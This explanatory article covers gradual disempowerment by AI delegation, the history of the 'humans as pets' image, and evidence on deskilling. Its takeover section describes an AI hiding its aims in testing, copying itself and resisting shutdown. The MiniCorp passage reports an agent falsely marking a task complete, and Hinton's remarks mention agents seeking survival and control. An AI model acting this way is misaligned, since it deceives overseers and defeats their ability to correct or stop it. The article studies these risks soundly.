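# Human dependence on machines that run firms and households: from the "humans as pets" image to gradual disempowerment

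## The scenario in outline

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose control of their future without any attack or revolt by machines. One decision at a time, they hand companies, homes and governments over to artificial intelligence (AI) that runs them better, and they end up living at its discretion. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named the scenario in a 2025 paper, but the worry is much older. The novelist Samuel Butler compared future humans to dogs and horses in 1863, and the best-known slogan, about machines keeping people as pets, goes back to a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. By October 2026 the subject had reached the general news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

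### A wholesaler and a household

In this scenario, a married couple own a plumbing-supply wholesaler with fourteen employees. They start by giving the invoices to an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself. The agent sends every bill on time and chases late payers, a job nobody at the firm liked. The couple then let it order valves and pipe, which the warehouse manager used to do from experience. It forecasts demand from the sales records and ties up less money in stock, so when the manager retires they see no reason to replace him. They hand over pricing next, because a rival across town has begun to change its prices several times a day and no person can keep up. Then the suppliers replace their telephone desks with agents, which settle terms with other agents in seconds.

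At home, the same couple let an AI assistant monitor their internet bill, and it finds a cheaper contract. Within a few years it also books the dentist, files their tax return, picks their insurance and moves savings between accounts. At first the couple check its choices, but they find few mistakes, and the checking takes up evenings they had hoped to free.

Ten years on, the agent proposes to drop some small customers whom the couple have served since they opened. They could veto the proposal and take the loss, but they cannot go back to choosing customers, stock and prices themselves. Nobody on the staff has placed an order by hand in years, the suppliers no longer answer the phone, and the bank lends to the firm based on accounts that the agent updates hourly. The couple still own the business and may legally switch the agent off, but the firm would fail within a month if they did. No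 machine ever disobeyed them, and it is hard to identify a decision they should have made differently.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the same pattern across a whole society, in which "each handover can look reasonable and remain well controlled", but the handovers together disempower people. According to the framework, market forces do little to limit this because companies barely consider losses such as dignity at work or the ability to direct one's own life when they assess their risks.

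### The seven steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Machines make some decisions better or more cheaply than people do, so people delegate those decisions.
2. Competition spreads delegation through firms, since a firm that holds back loses business to one that does not.
3. Convenience spreads delegation through homes.
4. Skills and alternatives fade, so people can no longer undo the step.
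5. People lose income from work, and with it their bargaining power.
6. Governments need their citizens less.
7. People live at the machines' discretion.

*Delegation* here means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make, whether or not the person can still overrule it. The couple delegated stock orders when the agent first placed one, even though either of them could have cancelled it. There is often a good case for delegation. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) cites research begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some domains. Collins has argued on those grounds for handing more decisions to AI, but admits that this advice is in tension with the worry about where delegation leads.

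If delegation goes far enough, a company becomes an *automated firm*, in which machines do both the work and the management, whoever owns it. The wholesaler would become one if machines also took over the warehouse and the vans, even if the couple still owned every share.

*Dependence* is the state in which taking a decision back from the machines would do more harm than people can bear. The wholesaler was already using its agents in its second year and had come to depend on them by its tenth. Much of the argument rests on this difference between use and dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the machines, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone defending the chain therefore has to explain how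 all three would fail, and evidence that people delegate a lot does not explain this.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital such as buildings, machines and shares. In the next step of the scenario, machines that replace workers could reduce this share even as total income rises. Workers would then lose bargaining power as well as pay, because they cannot pressure a firm by threatening to leave if it does not need them.

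*Disempowerment* is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In its mild form, *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. A former plumber, for example, might live comfortably on a public dividend in a town where automated firms decide what to build. In the severe form, *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure even basic needs, although the economy is rich. A family might be unable to afford food or electricity because automated firms outbid it for land and energy. Much of the disagreement about the scenario is over whether the mild form would lead to the severe one.

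*Alignment* is how far an AI system, or an institution such as a market or a state, does what people want. Under *explicit alignment*, people steer the institution deliberately, by voting or buying, as when voters throw out a government that let the hospitals decay. Under *implicit alignment*, the institution serves people because it needs their work. A king who wants soldiers and taxes has reason to feed his peasants, even if they can't vote. Oil can weaken that reason. A *rentier state* lives on income from a resource such as oil, so it needs little tax or work from its citizens, and its ruler can pay the army with money from oil exports. Step 6 is in effect the claim that AI could make many states less dependent on their citizens, as oil has done in some.

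Living at the machines' discretion means depending for one's welfare on decisions one can no longer change. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly. But it warns that people might hand over control without intending to, in a way that few of them would endorse.

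### How this differs from takeover and from misuse

Most writing about the loss of control over AI has dealt with *takeover*, in which AI systems deliberately seize control. In a typical story, a system conceals its aims during testing, copies itself to computers its developers cannot reach, and then resists every attempt to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, classes such cases as "active" loss of control. In the "passive" kind, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, fast or complex to oversee meaningfully, or that people have no incentive to oversee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in the machines' decisions as reasons people would delegate so much.

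According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), active loss of control requires an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include deception and the evasion of oversight. Gradual disempowerment needs machines that are cheap and good at their jobs, but they don't have to deceive anyone or evade oversight, so a laboratory could test every model for deception, find none, and still not have ruled it out. There is also no moment that would naturally raise an alarm. In 80,000 Hours' account, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI experience success rather than disempowerment, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the systems did have the better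 strategy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power bit by bit. The later steps of these scenarios depend heavily on this assumption. If machines stalled at their present ability, people would probably keep a great deal of work and, with it, much of their bargaining power.

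Misuse is another separate case, in which a few people use AI to gain power over the rest, as when a general orders obedient AI systems to help him seize the state. The systems may work exactly as their users intend. Somebody plans the act and profits from it, so the others at least know whom to oppose. In the slow scenario nobody needs to plan anything, although somebody may still profit. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured poll of experts) with 272 participants, imagined a case between the two. In it, people delegate more and more decisions to the same AI tools from the top two AI companies, and the owners of those companies gain influence over everyone else without having seized it.

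A slow loss of control could also make a takeover easier. According to Bengio and colleagues, the damage a misaligned AI system could do depends on how critical its environment is, what it can reach from there and what its permissions allow. A society that has, for sensible reasons, delegated its power grids and payments to AI agents has already put them in critical systems and given them access and permissions.

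### What is already happening and what is forecast

As of December 2026, AI agents can monitor a household's bills and bookings, do much of a small firm's paperwork, and manage a shop if people do the physical work. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When they run a business for months, they still make mistakes that a competent manager would avoid.

Delegation is already under way. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes an assistant that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It also notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user delegates the noticing and the legwork but still makes the final decision. *OpenAI brings its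 Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the assistant comes with a $20-a-month subscription. *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* (Mukherjee, 2026) explains how people who run a business alone can hand over back-office work to agents, and which safeguards keep the agents in check.

A few experiments go much further. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna is in effect the chief executive and chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit, and that Luna hired staff but mixed up their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. The shop is not yet an automated firm, because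 two full-time workers run the floor and their legal employer, according to Fortune (2026), is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay.

Machines can manage, but it is less clear that they manage *better* than people. *AutoVend* (2026) put five agents in charge of 20 simulated vending sites for 180 simulated days, and four of the agents did worse than a simple restocking rule. The agents that ran an online seller in *MiniCorp* (2026) had a more mixed record. One worked out from search and sales data how to rewrite product titles, a practice nobody had prescribed. Another received a request to pause listings for out-of-stock goods, sent back replies full of data, and marked the task complete without pausing any listings. Step 1 therefore holds today for many single decisions, but much less securely for running a whole firm.

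AI is spreading through workplaces quickly but unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025, while use by sector ranged from 18 per cent in information businesses to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. These figures include uses as minor as asking a chatbot a question, and they do not measure how much of the growth comes from competition. There may also be a stage before workers compete with agents that work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that they will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants.

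There is some early evidence of fading skills. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. That loss is real but small, and practice might reverse it. Nobody has yet shown a trade or a country passing the point where it could no longer take back control of its decisions, so the most important part of step 4 remains a forecast.

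National studies from Denmark and the United States found no relation between AI and overall employment, but other studies found that employment of younger workers has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A general loss of income from work is still a prediction, and economists disagree about it, partly because they have different views on whether AI will ever do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

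Only arguments and historical comparisons support the parts of the scenario in which governments no longer need their citizens and people live at the machines' discretion. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such outcomes are. One anonymous expert in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if things go on as they are and at 5 per cent with pragmatic countermeasures, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent lock-in of particular values as reasons.

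## Where the image of humans as pets comes from

Writers have long imagined that people might end up living at the discretion of machines, and they have usually compared those people to dogs, horses or cattle. Whether the comparison is comforting depends on why the machines would look after people, and writers since 1863 have given very different reasons.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler sailed for New Zealand in 1859 to make money from sheep, and got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he landed. Others were already connecting Darwin's theory with machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes the American botanist Asa Gray, who remarked in 1860 that if boats could breed, they would pass on a builder's improvements as cattle pass on theirs. Butler turned this sort of remark into a prediction in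 *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863.

Butler starts from how quickly machines had progressed, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, while plants and animals had barely changed. He thought machines developed by something like natural selection, because people keep and copy the ones that serve them best. This process could also make machines smaller. The watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. People were also steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act by themselves, and he thought this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Like the couple who let an agent run their wholesaler, each owner in Butler's account wants a better machine and doesn't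 intend to create a master.

Butler wrote that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected this to be rather pleasant, since people depend on their animals and on the whole treat them kindly. Machines would likewise depend on people to deliver their young, feed them, mend them when they were sick, and bury them or work their remains into new machines. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would be at least as badly off without mankind.

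In today's terms, Butler's machines are implicitly aligned with people, but only for as long as the machines need them. Butler was inconsistent about how long that would be. He first says that people will always make the new machines. A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because people want them to. Nothing would please "our infatuated race" more, he says, than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Machines were already helping to build machines, although he thought they were very far from reproducing on their own. By his own argument, machines that could do so would no longer have a reason to stay kind to people, and he gives no other.

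The letter's cheerful tone changes at the end. Butler writes that more men every day spend their lives tending machines, and that people should declare war on the machines at once and destroy every one. If a reader objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is an early but crude test for dependence, because it offers a choice only between keeping every machine and keeping none. For example, a town that could not live without pumps and ploughs might still refuse to let a machine run its bank.

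### *Erewhon*, and how serious Butler was

Two years later Butler tried out a nearly opposite view. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), also written for the *Press*, he treated machines as extra limbs that people had added to their bodies, and called people "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". If machines are limbs, they are not a separate race that could keep people as pets. But Butler returned to his first idea in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a later preface he says the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote.

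The novel's narrator visits a country that has given up its machines, and he quotes at length from "The Book of the Machines", which persuaded the people there to do so. Its fictional writer repeats the comparison with horses and dogs almost word for word, but attributes it to people he is attacking. He complains that many seem ready to "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be better off domesticated. Butler also made the comparison less reassuring. In 1863 he thought it reasonable to suppose that the machines would be kind, but in the novel there is only "reason to hope" so. The machines depend on people only "in a great measure", and although they will not eat anyone, they will rule "with a rod of iron".

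*Erewhon* also brings closer the day when machines stop needing people, which in the letter had to wait until machines could mate. *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains that in the novel, Butler argues a machine can count as reproducing without making a complete copy of itself, just as a flower has a reproductive system even though it relies on bees. He adds that machines already make most other machines, and that a complicated machine is more like a city than an animal. By that standard, machines were already reproducing in 1872, with people as one part of the process.

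The invented writer also gives a better account of dependence. He argues that suddenly taking steam away would not put people back where they were before they had it, because their numbers have grown in reliance on it. It would be as if the population had doubled overnight with no extra food. He concludes that people have to choose between a great deal of suffering now and being "gradually superseded by our own creatures". He blames their material interests for this position, since people spend so much time and money making machines "breed better and better" because each improvement seems to pay.

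In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, Butler called the idea an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun". The chapters were meant to show how plausible an absurd claim can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. He said his hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended religion by comparing it with the workings of nature. In the preface to the novel's second edition that summer, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Butler regretted that some reviewers had taken the chapters as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity.

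Butler's letter to Darwin is not entirely reliable, because he had reason to play down the chapters to a man he admired and feared he had offended. He also wrote about evolving machines four times in nine years, which suggests the idea was more than a joke to him, and commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. But if his own account is right, Butler wrote the best-known early version of the pet comparison to show how far a bad analogy can mislead a reader, which should worry anyone who uses the comparison in place of an argument. His intent does not affect whether his reasoning about need is sound.

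The modern commentary *darwin among the machines*, which borrows the letter's title, raises a further problem with Butler's starting point by doubting that people rule the planet now. If they don't, they have less power to lose than he supposed.

In George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled people out of work first and the most highly skilled later, until the human race subsides "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". The machines need nothing from people, and Eliot does not imagine them treating people kindly or keeping any as pets. Samuel Butler thought she had "cribbed" the idea from his *Erewhon*, although she knew Darwin and his work well enough to have had it herself.

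### Minsky's remark in *Life*

The slogan about pets comes from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an excited report in the American weekly *Life* in November 1970 on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The robot, whose name its makers spelled Shakey, was a box on wheels with a camera and a range finder, controlled by a computer in a nearby room. It understood about 100 words of English. Darrach watched a scientist type an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolled down the corridor, looking into each open room until it found the platform. The platform was too high for the robot's wheels, so Shakey pushed a ramp flush against it, drove up and shoved the block off.

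Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Darrach that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Many of Minsky's colleagues thought this timetable a little optimistic and said it would take fifteen years.

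No such machine existed in 1978 or 1985. Forecasts like this were common in the field. Open Philanthropy (2016) recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon once predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky's failed forecast is a good reason to doubt his sense of timing, but a much weaker reason to doubt the remark about pets, which gives no date and concerns what might happen once such machines exist.

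The remark comes near the end of the article, after passages on how heavily the country already relied on computers and why nobody could simply unplug them. Darrach then describes a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences that comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations and could destroy the social order, or mankind. "Once the computers got control," Minsky comments, "we might never get it back." He says people would survive "at their sufferance" and adds, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

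In context, this is a warning in which becoming pets is the good outcome. Unlike Butler's machines, Minsky's have no reason to feed people, so people can only hope to be lucky. His story also combines gradual disempowerment with takeover, since people hand over the economy for ordinary reasons but the disaster comes when a computer overrides its instructions.

It is less certain that Minsky used those exact words. Historians of AI have reported that he believed *Life* had misquoted him about the three to eight years, but it is unclear whether he also disowned the line about pets. He had a reputation for saying outrageous things. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to use any such remark unless Minsky had said it three times. Darrach reports the line about pets once. It should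 probably be read as a quip in a serious conversation rather than a considered prediction.

Darrach took his worries to Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory. Quillian hoped that people and machines could work together, but if they had to choose sides, his loyalties would go "to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". For someone with that loyalty, losing control to better minds is not obviously a disaster, so a warning like Minsky's has force only for people who already side with humans. Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with mail bombs, was at the other extreme. In his 1995 manifesto, he objected to a future in which people had become "domestic animals".

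### Shannon, Wozniak and Musk

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison as a cheerful forecast. When Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Liversidge then asked about a robot president of the United States. Shannon answered "Could be!" and supposed that by then nobody would speak of the United States any more.

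TechRadar gives a harsher version of the quotation, in which Shannon visualises the day when people are like dogs and adds, in the same sentence, "and I'm rooting for the machines". It presents this as a warning. In the reprinted interview, which differs slightly from the text that *Omni* magazine ran, Shannon says he is rooting for machines in answer to an earlier question, about whether he finds it depressing that chess computers are getting so strong. Joining the two answers makes him sound pleased that people will lose their place, whereas in the interview he sounds more like a man with a room full of chess machines who enjoys seeing them improve. His wife Betty said that some people got very angry when he said he was rooting for machines. In an interview two years later, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that machines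 "would take over".

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has used the image for various purposes. In 2011 he told a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast that people would become "the dogs of the house". As 9to5Mac quotes him, he reasoned that every new technology does work people used to do and so makes them less relevant, which would leave them with "the easy life". The forecast is somewhat regretful, and it is closer to gradual disempowerment than Minsky's remark because the machines don't have to override anybody.

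In March 2015 Wozniak warned that machines would "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently", according to Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak*, and wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. Two months later he said that "the machines won 200 years ago" because people had made them too important (MacDailyNews, 2015). Butler had ended his letter with much the same thought.

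Then in June, Wozniak presented the image as reassuring, telling a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that he had got over his fear and that things would "turn out really good for humans". Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports two reasons. The machines would be clever enough to know that they had to preserve nature, which includes people, and they would help people because people were the "gods originally". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* gives a third, that the machines will "realise they need us".

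None of these reasons is very strong. Butler also gave the third, but he could list the jobs that machines would need people to do, and Wozniak does not name any. A machine that wanted to preserve nature would protect the species but might not protect every person, just as conservationists cull deer. Gratitude towards one's makers is a human habit, and engineers would have to find a way to build it into a machine.

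Wozniak also said that the idea had led him to start feeding his dog filet steak, on the principle of doing unto others. HotHardware's *Woz Thinks AI Will Become Smarter Than Humans, Keep Us As Pets* reports this as a joke, but it shows the weakness of a pet's position, because the dog eats steak only if its owner happens to think of it. By 2023 his concern had changed, and he told CNN that he wasn't worried about AI itself but about the technology falling into the wrong hands (Fortune, 2023).

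Elon Musk also compared people to dogs, but as a warning. According to Snyder, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in a 2015 interview that once machines reached superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, they would treat people like "pet Labradors". Snyder's article puts this next to Wozniak's consolation, which describes nearly the same future. The two men differ mainly in whether they would mind it.

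### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has described dependence on AI differently: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents would quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, according to another Fortune (2025) article. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his argument that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient would not work. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

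Hinton is proposing something to build, whereas Minsky and Musk were describing what might happen to people. He concedes that people will not be in charge, but he would give machines a different reason to care for them. A mother looks after her baby whether or not the baby is useful to her. If engineers could reproduce that motive, machines might keep caring for people who had no work left to offer, a case that Butler's reassurance did not cover.

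But the control Hinton has in mind is narrow. A baby can get fed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or what its mother does all day. Most babies also grow up and start making such decisions themselves, and in his proposal Hinton doesn't say that people would. He designed the proposal for machines that seek more control, so it would help less in a society that has handed its decisions to machines that don't seek it.

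The proposal also depends on developers choosing to carry it out. When Hinton repeated it at a summit in New York in May 2026, he also warned that capitalism was driving AI development blindly, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026). Cognitive scientists disputed his account, partly over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for prediction. If it is only a tool, it might be taught to act like a mother, but it is harder to see what it would mean for it to care.

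The image has nevertheless stayed in use. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (October 2026), a news agency report from Spain, compares AI to a mother, but also to a tiger cub that a family raises at home and that eats them when it grows up. The tiger comparison reverses the roles, making AI the pet and humans its owners.

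## How convenience turns into dependence

By 1970 computer scientists were already describing how delegation could turn into dependence, and researchers have recently begun to measure parts of the process.

### Why an off switch might not help

The *Life* article that carried Minsky's remark about pets also described how computers might come to run a country. Darrach reported that AI experts expected the economy to grow too complex for planners in industry and government, who would "gradually delegate" control of it to computers. The Department of Defense might let machines direct military policy because they were cheaper and reacted faster. Diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Russian policy by simulating the Soviet state. All these officials would give up power without meaning to, while trying to do their jobs well.

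Darrach thought the United States already depended on its computers. If somebody disconnected them, he wrote, the telephone network, the power grids, the airlines and the distribution of food might break down completely. He asked why people couldn't just unplug a computer that got out of hand. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a whole economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that America would be at their mercy with its own system switched off. This second reason would apply even to a country that could manage without the system. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential.

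In 1976 John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, suggested a rule that might seem to avoid the problem. Commenting on a paper in which Minsky discussed HAL, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, McCarthy distinguished programs that give advice from programs with the power to act. He thought people should not give that power to a program they poorly understand where its actions could lead to disaster. He also pointed out that people can use a program's advice as a source of ideas or follow it trustingly.

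The couple who own the wholesaler could have obeyed McCarthy's rule by letting their agent recommend orders and approving each one themselves. That would have protected them from an absurd order for ten thousand taps. But if they had approved every recommendation without first working out for themselves what to buy, they would have had no more practice than if the agent had done the buying. McCarthy's rule protects against sudden disasters much better than against a slow loss of skill.

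### Kaczynski's argument about drift

Theodore Kaczynski's 1995 manifesto contains the best-known statement of the argument that people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. Kaczynski was a former mathematician whose bombing campaign lasted 17 years. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a wide readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

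Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

In Kaczynski's scenario, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. He says that people would not choose to hand over power and that the machines would not seize it. Meanwhile, society would become so complex that people could no longer understand the decisions that kept it running. By then they would have drifted into depending on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

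Minsky had made a similar point about the harm that switching the machines off would cause, but Kaczynski adds that people would no longer know what to do without them. A country could prepare for a short interruption by storing a year's food, but once that ran out, somebody would have to plan the harvests and deliveries.

If people instead keep control, Kaczynski expects an ordinary person to control a car or a personal computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. He thinks this is already true, but that the future elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A more humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a kind one would meet everybody's physical needs, find them all a hobby, and give "treatment" to anyone who was still dissatisfied. He compares people to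 domestic animals at the end of this scenario, so in his version the owners are human.

The two branches are harder to separate than Kaczynski suggests. If the decisions are too complex for anyone to understand, the elite might drift into dependence along with everyone else. But an elite that still understood its machines could hold power over other people without any such drift, so losing skills is only one way for most people to lose control.

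Kaczynski also doesn't explain why people would let every alternative disappear. Hospitals keep generators in case the power fails, and a society could in principle keep some people practiced at working without the machines for the same reason. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have found this reassuring, but in Kaczynski's account people also drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

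### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical country lets machines run its economy. At first the machines produce 105 units of output a year, whereas people could produce 100 without them. Machine-run output then grows by 10 per cent a year, while what people could produce unaided falls by 5 per cent a year because they are out of practice. The share of output lost by switching the machines off after *t* years is 1 − (100 × 0.95^*t*) / (105 × 1.10^*t*).

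| Years since the handover | Machine-run output | What people could produce unaided | Output lost by switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 127 | 90 | 29% |
| 4 | 154 | 81 | 47% |
| 5 | 169 | 77 | 54% |
| 10 | 272 | 60 | 78% |

If the country needs 80 units to feed everyone, during the fifth year it loses the ability to do so without the machines. Until then, switching them off would make people poorer, but afterwards some people would go hungry. Nobody is likely to notice the change, because output is higher than ever and the country has no reason to measure what people could produce without the machines.

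Growing machine output makes the losses in the table look dramatic, but it doesn't cause the hunger. If people kept all their skills, switching the machines off after ten years would cut output by 63 per cent but would leave 100 units, as much as people could make at the start. If the machines never improved and skills still faded, switching them off after ten years would cut output by only 43 per cent, but the country would have been unable to feed itself without them since the fifth year. The argument therefore depends mainly on how fast skills fade. At 2 per cent a year the fallback would last eleven years, and if enough people stayed in practice it would last indefinitely.

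A population can also outgrow what it could support without its machines, as Butler's fictional writer argued about steam. If the food requirement in the example rose by 2.5 per cent a year, it would pass 100 units after about nine years. Switching off the machines would then cause hunger even if nobody had lost any skill.

The example also assumes that people switch everything off at once. Suppose instead that after ten years they keep the machines running while they retrain, and their unaided output recovers by 5 per cent a year. It would rise from 60 back to 80 in about six years. A country that could not survive a sudden shutdown might therefore manage a gradual one, if it was willing to fund years of practice that looked unnecessary.

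Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, gives a reason firms might not notice that they are losing their human fallback. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work, and they hire fewer people. The firm then slowly loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, along with the junior staff who would have learned it. Rohde emphasises that this can happen without conspiracy or bad faith. The paper is a theoretical synthesis that relies mostly on evidence from software, and it doesn't measure how fast the loss happens.

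Retirement alone could erode a country's ability to work without machines fairly quickly. If a fortieth of the original workforce retired each year and no newcomers learned to work unaided, that ability would fall by a fifth in eight years, even if the remaining workers forgot nothing.

### Evidence that people lose skills

People often do better work with AI, but *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI, warns that this does not show what they can still do alone. Researchers have to test people without AI to find that out.

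The study of doctors that Bengio and colleagues cite is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

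The drop may not have been a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many procedures in the second period. The patients were also slightly younger, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a "contested first signal" and notes that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, less than without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides their skill had changed.

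Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the system made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the problem was attention, which a doctor might recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

A larger trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell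 back to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence because the researchers planned it in advance and collected far more cases, though some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. It also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system much, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

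Two other publications give little support for a general loss of skill among doctors. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a single centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of a loss in only one study, the Polish one. But none of this research tested doctors who had gone years without doing the task themselves, as in the worked example.

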